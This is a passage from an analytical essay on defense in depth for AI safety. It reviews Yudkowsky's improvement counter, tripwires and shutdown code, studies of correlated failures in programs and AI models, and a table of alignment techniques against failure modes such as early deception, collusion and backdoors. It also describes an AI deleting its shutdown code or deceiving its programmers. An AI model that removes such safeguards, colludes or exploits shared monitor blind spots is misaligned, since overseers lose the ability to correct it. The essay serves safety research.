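Most of these texts don't attack anyone by name, and they aren't a sustained attack on Friendly AI. Hendrycks and colleagues list a 2016 agenda by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as related work on similar topics, and don't accuse it of relying on a single solution. Hendrycks and Mazeika complain that the literature on AI and existential risk tends to use "a form of inchoate hazard analysis", but that criticism covers the whole field, including people who had never agreed with Yudkowsky.

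In their forum posts, Hendrycks and Woodside come closer to naming whom they are criticising. They object to researchers who start by imagining a superintelligence and then ask how to prove it completely safe. Anyone familiar with the field would have thought of MIRI. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that deep learning seldom allows such proofs, and that starting this way rules out safeguards that might work on weaker systems or in a world with several powerful AIs. But they presented their own approach as "complementary" to the existing ones.

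They also conceded to the opposing side that people shouldn't expect to restrain a system far more intelligent than everything else in the world, and wrote that it is therefore extremely important never to let one AI get that far ahead. Yudkowsky would agree that people shouldn't expect to restrain such a system, but he would doubt that anyone could prevent an AI from gaining that lead. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it can be prevented.

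In online discussion, defenders of the Swiss cheese model were more direct. They accused the "agent foundations" community, which does mathematical research on idealised agents in the tradition of MIRI, of ignoring the model completely. This accusation is easier to support than the claim that MIRI's researchers believed one perfect component would be enough.

Dung and Mai apply their label, the "unitary model", to alignment research in general, which they say people have traditionally seen as a search for *the* solution to the alignment problem. They cite Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) for this tradition, so the label doesn't single out the Friendly AI writers. Whether it fits those writers depends on what they wrote about backup measures.

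Dung and Mai also use layers differently from the 2021 agenda. They compare seven techniques, all meant to make the AI itself safe through its training or design, and set aside monitoring and the organisation around the AI. The 2021 agenda would place most of those techniques in a single layer, alignment. A developer could therefore follow their advice, combine several methods of giving an AI good goals, and still have nothing in place if all of them fail. Dung and Mai recognise this and describe the measures they left out as promising parts of a complete defence.

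### How far developers and governments have adopted it

By 2025 two leading AI companies had endorsed defense in depth. Dung and Mai report that OpenAI lists it as a core principle in *How we think about safety and alignment*. They also report that Google DeepMind, in its account of its technical approach, explicitly appeals to it when discussing misuse, in which people use an AI to cause harm. DeepMind's plan for misaligned AI has a similar structure, using training to align the model and then monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if it isn't aligned. Dung and Mai also cite Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models and considers his field one layer in such a defense. The companies' endorsements are statements of intent, and their safeguards may not yet live up to them.

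Governments' advisers also began to favor layered safeguards. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an international group of experts wrote that "no single line of defence should be relied upon", and suggested that several independent, overlapping layers "may be advisable". The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was less tentative and called defense in depth "helpful" for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. It also stressed that some layers lie outside the model, such as controls on training data. The experts gave this advice because, in a passage that Dung and Mai quote, they found that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs".

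The experts also discussed safety cases, which developers of aircraft and medical devices already have to make. In a safety case, the developer makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product's risk stays below a limit set by the regulator. The argument needn't depend on layers of safeguards or on the model's goals. A developer might show that a model is too weak to do unacceptable harm, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. But a safety case can leave out important dangers. To address this, the *International AI Safety Report* describes a proposal to have outside experts write an opposing "risk case" for regulators to read alongside it.

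Some people who study safety think AI researchers have adopted the wrong lesson. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of past disasters and their implications for AI, treats the Swiss cheese model as an older idea that safety science has moved beyond. Its main recommendation is to design systems without the hazards in the first place, as a chemical engineer might replace a poisonous solvent with water, and it finds that AI research pays too little attention to this. Yudkowsky also wanted to remove the danger at its source, but he thought the source was the AI's goals, whereas an engineer might prefer not to build such a powerful agent at all.

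## Did the Friendly AI writers rely on one perfect component?

In section 4.7 of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky warned against piling up safeguards, but he designed several later in the same text. He led up to them by discussing Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve its own problem-solving rules. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered it risky to switch on, though he thought there had been a real, if tiny, chance of a hard takeoff. By contrast, physicists on the Manhattan Project had allegedly put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and they took it seriously enough to do the calculations that ruled it out. Yudkowsky complained, as a safety engineer would, that Eurisko's only safeguard was that a hard takeoff turned out to be impossible.

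### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky proposed that if an AI suddenly starts improving fast, it should slow down and wait for its programmers to catch up. He called this "controlled ascent". His reason was that an AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code determine when a takeoff becomes possible, and neither depends on how good its goals are.

The simplest version is a counter. Suppose a program like Eurisko normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day, such as a new rule of thumb or a better parameter setting. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter pages the programmers, saves the program's state and shuts it down. The program has to check the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

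A more general version counts only the improvements that no programmer has approved. A programmer who has been watching and sees nothing wrong presses a key to approve everything up to half an hour earlier. At the normal pace, the whole team could take two weeks off and come back to 14,000 unapproved improvements, well under the limit. At 10,000 an hour, somebody would have to approve them at least every five hours.

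Yudkowsky thought an immediate shutdown was too harsh, "verging on the adversarial", so he added stages. The programmers get an early alert when the count reaches 10,000. At 50,000, the system stops trying to improve itself but keeps running. Automatic learning might still raise the count a little, and if it reaches 51,000, the system saves its state and shuts down.

Most of the counter's alarms would be false, because most bursts of improvement would fizzle out. Yudkowsky didn't mind, since programmers would want to be present for a sudden change anyway. He recommended the counter for every self-improving system, including those that nobody intended to become generally intelligent.

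He also called it "only a makeshift safeguard". The counter records how many improvements the AI makes, not how good they are. An AI might reach general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. It might also delete the counter, mistaking it for a bug.

### Safeguards the AI has to agree with

Unlike a primitive program, a more advanced one may notice that it spent the night switched off and conclude that the interruption was bad for its goals. Yudkowsky therefore wrote that beyond a certain point safeguards "must be cooperative", meaning that the AI's own goals have to justify them.

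On Yudkowsky's account, a Friendly AI improves itself because it expects the improved version to do more good. But it also knows that it can be wrong, and that improving without outside guidance might make it less Friendly. He suggested that after 50,000 unreviewed improvements, the value it places on further growth should fall from +1,000 to −100, making the next improvement slightly undesirable, and then to −10,000 at a second limit. The improvements already made keep their value, so the AI has no reason to undo them. An AI that understood the purpose of these limits would even tell the programmers about improvements the counter had missed.

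For an AI at an intermediate stage, he combined three measures:

- At 50,000 unreviewed improvements, the AI has a goal of not improving itself further.
- At 51,000, it has a goal of saving its state and shutting down.
- At 51,050, ordinary program code shuts it down whatever its goals are.

The last measure is a layer in the engineer's sense, because it is there in case the first two fail. Yudkowsky even thought it would work better undocumented. But he allowed it only if a later, more capable version of the AI could discover the code and agree that the earlier version had needed it, or at least accept that the programmers had made an honest mistake.

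The three measures are much less independent than they look. An AI whose goals have gone wrong may ignore both of the first two. The programmed shutdown can still work if the goals are bad, but only until the AI knows all of its own code and can remove the shutdown. After that, safety depends entirely on the AI's goals. Yudkowsky expected almost all such restrictions to lapse eventually, once the AI understood its programmers well enough to predict anything they might tell it. He wrote that this was no cause for alarm, because the restrictions exist to compensate for stupidity and error, which a superintelligence would have outgrown. A safety engineer would be alarmed, because the backups disappear just as the AI becomes most powerful.

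Yudkowsky later described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete" on his website, so it would be unfair to judge the Friendly AI writers mainly on one section of an old text. An argument on LessWrong in 2013 is better evidence of his mature view.

### Core and fallback strategies

The argument began with a post questioning the Singularity Institute's plan. Its author wanted the institute to pursue stopgap security measures alongside its theory of Friendliness. Each measure would be fallible, but together they might be good enough. The author granted that the measures would be useless in a hard takeoff but hoped a slower one would give them time to work.

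Yudkowsky replied that critics were attacking a straw man, and that he wasn't after perfect safety. He worried that people content with a plan that seems to have a 40 percent chance of working will never examine it closely enough to see that its real chance is about zero. A research assistant in cryptography agreed, writing that no professional cryptographer promises perfect security and that even a published proof can be wrong. The assistant had seen a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal fail when a student tried to implement it.

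Another commenter explicitly argued for defense in depth. An AI could run inside a confined system with tripwires to signal if something was wrong with its goals.

Yudkowsky accepted tripwires, within limits. Code could suspend the AI the moment it starts looking for a way to deceive its programmers, and people could watch for warning signs that nobody yet knows how to describe in code. He called these "fallback strategies rather than core strategies", and thought they were useful for revealing that the core strategy had failed while its makers could still abandon it. He objected to people who would detect a problem, patch it, and announce that the AI was back on track.

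That objection is sound engineering. An alarm is evidence about the whole design, and a patch may remove only the symptom the alarm could detect.

But Yudkowsky's tripwires have the same weakness as his counter, because the code has to stay in place while the AI rewrites itself. Twelve years after *Creating Friendly AI*, he still thought safeguards inside the AI needed its cooperation. The AI would have to prefer being suspended and examined to carrying on, and he considered giving it such goals a hard, unsolved problem.

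The defender of layers pointed out that two defenses must be safer than one unless they always fail together or one weakens the other. Someone replied that a superhuman AI would almost certainly find a single weakness that defeats all the defenses. A third participant thought this dispute missed Yudkowsky's point, which they took to be that defenses make an AI with badly designed goals safer but not safe enough to build, while well-designed goals might make it safe enough.

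Suppose an AI with bad goals causes a disaster 90 percent of the time, an AI with good goals does so 2 percent of the time, and the defenses halve both figures. Even with the defenses, the first AI has a 45 percent risk of disaster, which is so high that nobody should build it. Whether to go ahead therefore depends on the goals. But the defenses also cut the second AI's risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the argument gives no reason to leave them out.

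The participants also had a practical reason for neglecting layers. One of them noted that universities and companies were already working on computer security and encryption, while hardly anybody else was working on an AI's goals, so a tiny institute should concentrate on goals. This is a good way to divide up research, but a company about to switch on a powerful AI needs all of the parts.

### A billion chances to fail

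Yudkowsky had a mathematical reason to expect that a plan with an apparent 40 percent chance of success would almost certainly fail. Small risks of corrupted goals build up over many self-modifications. *Creating Friendly AI* says little about this, but a later technical post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, uses it to explain the programme's interest in mathematical proof. The aim was to avoid adding a separate chance of catastrophe with each self-modification, not to achieve absolute safety.

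If each of *N* changes has an independent chance *p* of a catastrophic failure, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^N, so:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Yudkowsky usually spoke of a billion changes, which gives the following results:

| Chance of failure per change | Chance of at least one failure in a billion changes |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 63% |
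| 1 in 10 billion | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1% |

To keep the total risk at 1 percent, *p* must be about 0.01 divided by a billion, or 10⁻¹¹. Layered safeguards looked strong because their chances of failure were multiplied together, but here the chances of success are multiplied, so the chance that every change succeeds shrinks as the AI makes more changes.

Testing can't establish a failure rate that low, since it would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble actual use. MIRI (2014) published a transcript of Yudkowsky debating this with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, two machine-learning researchers, and Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give. Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee for the cases it covers and no others. After 1,000 good draws from a barrel, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel.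 An AI that has become superintelligent faces choices it never had during testing, so a guarantee based on those tests wouldn't cover them.

Even with a method that fails only once in a million changes, an AI that changed itself a billion times would almost certainly ruin its goals. The calculation is a strong argument against casual self-modification if the AI makes a vast number of dangerous changes, the danger per change stays the same, and nobody corrects a failure before the next change.

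Yudkowsky told Steinhardt and Amodei that the strictest standards apply to the parts that control the AI's policies and its self-modification. A part that only suggests proofs can be as messy as its designers like, provided that something reliable checks the proofs and the messy part can't break out and damage the rest. This reduces the number of dangerous changes. If an AI made only 100 changes to its critical parts, a failure rate of one in 10,000 per change would hold the total risk to 1 percent.

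The danger per change might also fall. A commenter on LessWrong noted that if the chances of failure at successive stages are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to less than 1.2 percent however long the AI continues. An AI that gets better at checking its own changes might achieve a similar decline. Just keeping each error small isn't enough, though. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) suggests, as one interpretation of its results, that an agent's values can drift even when the error at every step is bounded.

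Researchers have since built this idea into methods for self-improving software. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the simplest schedule. The first change may use half of a fixed error budget, the second a quarter, and so on, so the total never exceeds the budget as long as each limit holds given everything that happened before. The limits shrink so quickly that, with a budget of 1 percent, the thirtieth change would need a failure rate below 10⁻¹¹.

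In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), the AI may keep a change only if a statistical test shows that it improves performance. The paper uses a gentler schedule, in which the allowance for the *k*-th test is proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)), but a budget of 1 percent would still leave the billionth test with less than one part in a hundred trillion. The experiment is also much more limited than Yudkowsky's scenario, because the underlying language model stays frozen and adjusts only three settings of the software around it, such as how many steps it may take.

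These error budgets offer only narrow protection. *SGM* (2025), which spreads a lifetime budget over an AI's changes to itself, limits the chance of accepting a change that fails to improve the measured target. It doesn't limit rare, catastrophic losses or repair a badly chosen objective. It also proves that the expected number of accepted changes is finite unless the evidence behind the decisions grows. Without that growth, an AI that kept to its budget would eventually stop changing itself. A LessWrong commenter had similarly predicted that a careful person offered billions of changes to their own mind would either end up with very different values or work out how much confidence each change required and decline most of them.

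The assumption that nobody corrects failures matters most for layered safeguards. If people reviewed the AI and undid 99 out of every 100 corruptions of its goals before they caused harm, the permitted failure rate per change would rise a hundredfold, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹. Yudkowsky's own counter, which would pause the AI after every 50,000 changes, would allow 20,000 such reviews in a billion changes. The requirement would still be very demanding, but human review would help the AI's self-modification meet it.

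Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would correct its own goals. In the MIRI conversation, he said that "reality bites back" when an AI has a false belief, because its predictions fail and the healthy parts of its mind can notice. But if a tenth of its goals change, no failed prediction reveals the change, even though the other nine-tenths are intact. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs might misunderstand the world badly enough to fail before they could do much damage. Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to work to be safe, but that it can work and still be unsafe. He seems right, and this makes correction from outside more valuable.

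### The part that always has to work

Yudkowsky preferred to remove the independent risk altogether. He conceded that an AI's reasoning about the world would only probably be right, but he wanted "something that always works" at the core of self-modification, because that core would resemble a program that proves theorems. If every change requires a valid proof, each of a billion changes need not carry its own separate risk.

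But they would all share the risk that the proof system or its assumptions are wrong. A flaw in the core could let through the first bad change and every one after it. Gwern notes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that little is known, beyond anecdotes, about how often published proofs are wrong or which methods reduce the errors. A computer can check the steps of a proof far more reliably than a human referee can, but it can't check the definition of safety behind the proof. The core is the nearest thing in the Friendly AI programme to the single perfect component that critics describe.

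Even so, its designers expected to need redundancy. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, compared the task in the same conversation to sending a robot to Mars. Engineers test some parts statistically, prove that others have certain properties, and add spare hardware to protect against errors caused by cosmic rays. He said an AI would need all of this and a lot more. When Steinhardt asked about a 99.999 percent guarantee, Yudkowsky said he would accept it. He also thought it plausible that an early version would need people in the loop while its makers were unsure of their theory, although he was scathing about anyone who hoped human oversight would let them avoid the basic problem. In 2017 Yudkowsky still accepted outside measures as backstops.

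The Friendly AI writers proposed backups and gave sensible rules for using them, so the charge that they ignored layers is too strong. But they gave the backups little attention. In the 2013 exchange, one participant agreed that fallback strategies were secondary but complained of having seen very little from Yudkowsky on their value. The only text anyone mentioned in reply was the 2001 section on controlled ascent.

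The charge that their layers depend on the AI's goals is much harder to answer. A mature AI stops at 50,000 improvements because it wants to, and it leaves a tripwire in its code because it agrees with the tripwire's purpose. If its goals are corrupted, the safeguards meant to catch the corruption may fail too. Only the programmed shutdown at 51,050 did not depend on the AI's goals, and Yudkowsky expected it to last only until the AI could read all of its own code.

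## When the layers share their weaknesses

Safeguards that all depend on the AI's goals are exposed to common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. A flood might reach every backup pump, or a factory might fit the same faulty spring in every relief valve. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

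The beta-factor model is a simple way to put a number on the problem. It divides each safeguard's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from a cause that disables every safeguard at once, and the rest strike each safeguard separately. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, then approximately:

P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If three layers each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the product rule gives a 0.001 chance that all three fail together. If instead a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that makes all three fail, that cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The remaining, independent failures coincide with probability 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total chance that all three fail is then about 0.011, eleven times the figure for independent layers.

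| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, no shared causes | Chance that all fail, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 |

When layers share causes of failure, adding more layers can't bring the risk below βp, which is 1 percent here. Going from three layers to six would barely reduce the risk. Keeping three layers but halving the shared fraction would cut it from 1.1 percent to about 0.6 percent.

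The model is crude, because a real shared cause may disable two layers and leave the third working. It also needs a value for β. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past breakdowns, but AI safeguards have no comparable records. The best available evidence comes from experiments on how often programs and AI models fail together.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped to make programs reliable through redundancy. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used the same method for its signals. The method's predicted reliability depended on the versions failing independently, an assumption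 nobody had properly tested.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STAMP, asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out the faults that several programs shared.

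They ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program. They estimated that a real system might take about twenty years to encounter that many unusual events. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

But the programs often failed together. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 tests on which two or more failed. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

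One pair of programs from different universities shows how misleading an overall failure rate can be. Program 3, from Virginia, failed on only 0.23 percent of all tests, or about one in 435. Program 20, from California, failed on 936 tests, and program 3 also failed on 325 of those, so as a backup for program 20 it would have failed about one in three times it was needed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. To find out whether three points lie on a line, a program can treat one point as the corner of an angle and check whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Even the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several mistakes that others had made.

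About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If so, screening each safeguard carefully could improve each one but leave a larger share of their remaining failures in common.

Knight and Leveson had studied one small program, and they wrote that an N-version system with enough versions might still be reliable enough. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their result has held up well in the later experiments on AI.

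Safeguards can fail together even without an accident that disables them all. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains this with a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Let *b(x)* be the chance that one safeguard fails on case *x*, and *t(x)* the chance that a second one does. Even if they fail independently on any given case, averaging over all the cases gives:

P(both fail) = E[b(X)] × E[t(X)] + Cov(b(X), t(X))

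E means the average over cases. The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one safeguard are also hard for the other. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each safeguard fails on 55 percent of hard cases and 5 percent of easy ones. Each then fails 10 percent of the time overall. Multiplying those rates gives a 1 percent chance that both fail, but the real figure is 3.25 percent, almost all of it from the hard cases.

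### AI models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other AI models. The checking model is a useful safeguard only if it detects the other model's mistakes.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI coding agents. They gave the same anti-missile specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and asked for the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

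The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than needed to contain them when they are nearly in a line. The same mistake appeared in different programming languages and in programs written by different companies' models.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence for the method. But the improvement is less general than it looks, because one program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Voting is very good at overruling one terrible program, but it can't fix a mistake that two of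 the three programs share. Almost a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 tests each on average.

In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs from twelve models for 224 programming problems, again in several languages, and discarded those that failed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66 percent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input a program has to accept, the figure was about 72 percent. This pattern is bad for safeguards because they matter most in unusual situations.

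Nogueira and colleagues found that letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions. A developer who uses a second copy of a model to monitor the first, with a prompt telling it to be suspicious, may therefore get a less independent check than expected.

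Mixing models made voting more effective, but groups of five programs from a single model were still more reliable in absolute terms (0.94) than mixed groups (0.91). This is probably because more programs from the strong models survived the screening, so the single-model groups contained more good programs to begin with.

The same problem appears outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random choice.

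Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Nogueira and colleagues found that their stronger models had more distinctive failures, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result. But Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail on the same test, while Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Strong models could fail together less often and still tend to give the same wrong answer when they do.

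Agreement on wrong answers is especially problematic when one model grades another, because the grader marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that graders inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from their own company. They report that Goel and others (2025) reached similar results with a measure that also accounts for each model's confidence. Goel's study also found that models acting as judges favored models that resembled them, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, AI oversight of AI will become less independent just as the systems it oversees become more dangerous.

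These experiments mostly concern votes, in which the majority has to be right. Defense in depth requires only one safeguard to work, so it should suffer less from shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) allows a rough comparison. A majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. But at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

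All fifteen models were wrong together on about one question in 60, perhaps partly because a few of the official answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened only about once in 33,000 questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time. Adding monitors also increases false alarms if any one of them can stop an action. Fifteen independent monitors, each with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, would block more than half of all harmless actions.

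### Seven alignment techniques and their failure modes

Multiple-choice questions are a long way from the failures that worry people who study catastrophic risk. Dung and Mai tried to address those directly, although they had to rely on argument instead of measurement. They took seven techniques for making an AI safe:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.
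- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model learns what the supervisor meant and not its mistakes.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
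- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, developers train a better AI on the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

They then asked which of seven failure modes might defeat each technique. Developers may find a technique too expensive or too damaging to performance. AI may become extremely capable or advance in sudden jumps. A model may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Several AIs may collude. "Emergent misalignment" may occur, as when models trained to write insecure code started behaving badly in unrelated areas. Judging a piece of work may be no easier than doing it. A model may also behave well in training but apply its lessons dangerously in new situations.

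In this table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique. The entries follow Dung and Mai's table, with a note where their text contradicts it.

| Technique | Too costly | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is hard | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
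| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear (text: yes) | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no (text: yes) | no (text: yes) | no | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six failure modes, and RLHF has five of them. A developer who combined all three techniques would still be exposed to those five. These techniques overlap most in their weaknesses, and they also fit most easily into the way companies already train models.

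Dung and Mai cite an experiment that supports this worry. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave a model a "backdoor", a hidden tendency to misbehave when its input contained a particular trigger. The backdoor remained even after they combined RLHF, further training on good examples, and training on deliberately difficult inputs.

The contradictions between the table and the text affect the conclusions. Dung and Mai consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure modes. In the table, iterated amplification has two, the same number as representation engineering. But Dung and Mai also write that AIs working on separate parts of a task might deceive people or collude, which would bring the total to four. The table is probably wrong about deception at least, because they later write that deception may threaten every technique except debate and Scientist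 AI.

The table marks capability jumps as unclear for Scientist AI, but the text lists them as a failure mode, on the grounds that goals might emerge in a sufficiently capable system and that even a superintelligent chatbot without goals could be dangerous. With this correction, Scientist AI still does well, with two definite failure modes and one open question. It may also be so costly that no company builds it.

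Dung and Mai prefer to combine debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering could miss, and representation engineering should withstand most of the conditions that defeat debate, such as collusion. At one point they write as if deception were representation engineering's only weakness, but their table and detailed analysis both add dangerous generalization, which also threatens debate. The pair therefore covers almost every condition but leaves open dangerous generalization, the one that threatens six of the seven techniques.

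Representation engineering and Scientist AI would be a better match in theory, since they share no definite failure mode in the table or the text. But Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would pay the cost of Scientist AI, and say that much more research is needed to show whether it can be combined with current training methods.

Dung and Mai stress that all of this is tentative. A "yes" in the table means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition, so two techniques with the same "yes" needn't fail in the same cases. Knight and Leveson found an example in their programs, where four students wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves. The mistake caused dozens of failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

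All seven techniques shape the model itself, so the analysis also doesn't show whether a monitor, a limit on the AI's permissions or an emergency shutdown would fail under the same conditions. These are the layers that critics of motivation-only safety most want to add.

### Choosing a layer that fails elsewhere

The useful question about a second safeguard is how often it fails when the first one has already failed:

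P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose a company has a safeguard that misses 10 percent of an AI's dangerous actions, and it can afford one more. The first candidate misses only 5 percent of dangerous actions overall, but it is so similar to the existing safeguard that it misses 40 percent of the ones that safeguard misses. The second candidate misses 20 percent of dangerous actions, whether or not the existing safeguard catches them. Adding the first candidate would let 4 percent of dangerous actions past both safeguards, while adding the second would let through only 2 percent. The company should therefore buy the second, even though it misses four times as many dangerous actions when tested alone.

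Dung and Mai likewise argue that researchers should often prioritize a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the others. There are exceptions. If the first candidate missed only 15 percent of what got past the existing safeguard, it would be the better choice despite the overlap.

A company can estimate the conditional failure rate by collecting cases that the first safeguard missed and showing them to the second. Ghanem proposes a similar test for AI that reviews code. The test compares how often the reviewer misses flaws the AI programmer produced with how often it misses flaws somebody planted independently. If the reviewer misses 30 percent of the programmer's flaws and 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the reviewer and programmer have similar blind spots. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence.

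Buying the second model from another company may not lower the ratio much, because companies train their models on overlapping public text and code. Ghanem expects more from checks that do not come from a language model. For example, a rule that blocks every bank transfer above a fixed amount does not depend on a learned idea of what a suspicious transfer looks like. But such checks cover only what their designers thought of, so an AI that sends a hundred small transfers would pass. Ghanem also acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether AIs that write, defend and attack software all fail together, so that part of the argument remains a hypothesis.

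People can also be a different kind of layer, but only if they form their own opinion. A reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first tends to adopt its assumptions. Ghanem therefore recommends asking reviewers for their judgment before showing them the AI's.

For motivation-only safety, the first layer is the AI's goals. A monitor has to work when those goals are bad, so performing well alongside a well-behaved model doesn't show that it will. Developers can build test models with known bad goals, as Hubinger and colleagues did with their backdoor, and see what a monitor catches. A few hundred trials would reveal a 40 percent miss rate.

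Testing cannot establish that safeguards fail almost independently, just as it cannot establish that a single safeguard almost never fails. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper that discusses N-version programming, Butler and Finelli argued that at very high levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. They also considered the other arguments for independence too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

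The programs and models in most of these experiments also had nothing to gain if the safeguards failed. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an essay in favor of using many techniques, concedes that a powerful misaligned AI might defeat them all at once.

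## Leveson's accident model and her quarrel with the Swiss cheese picture

Backup parts and independent safeguards help when something fails, but they help much less with accidents in which every part does what its designers asked. Nancy Leveson, who had tested the 27 anti-missile programs with John Knight, developed the accident model STAMP at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly to explain such accidents. One of her main examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA launched in January 1999 and lost during its descent.

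### An accident without a broken part

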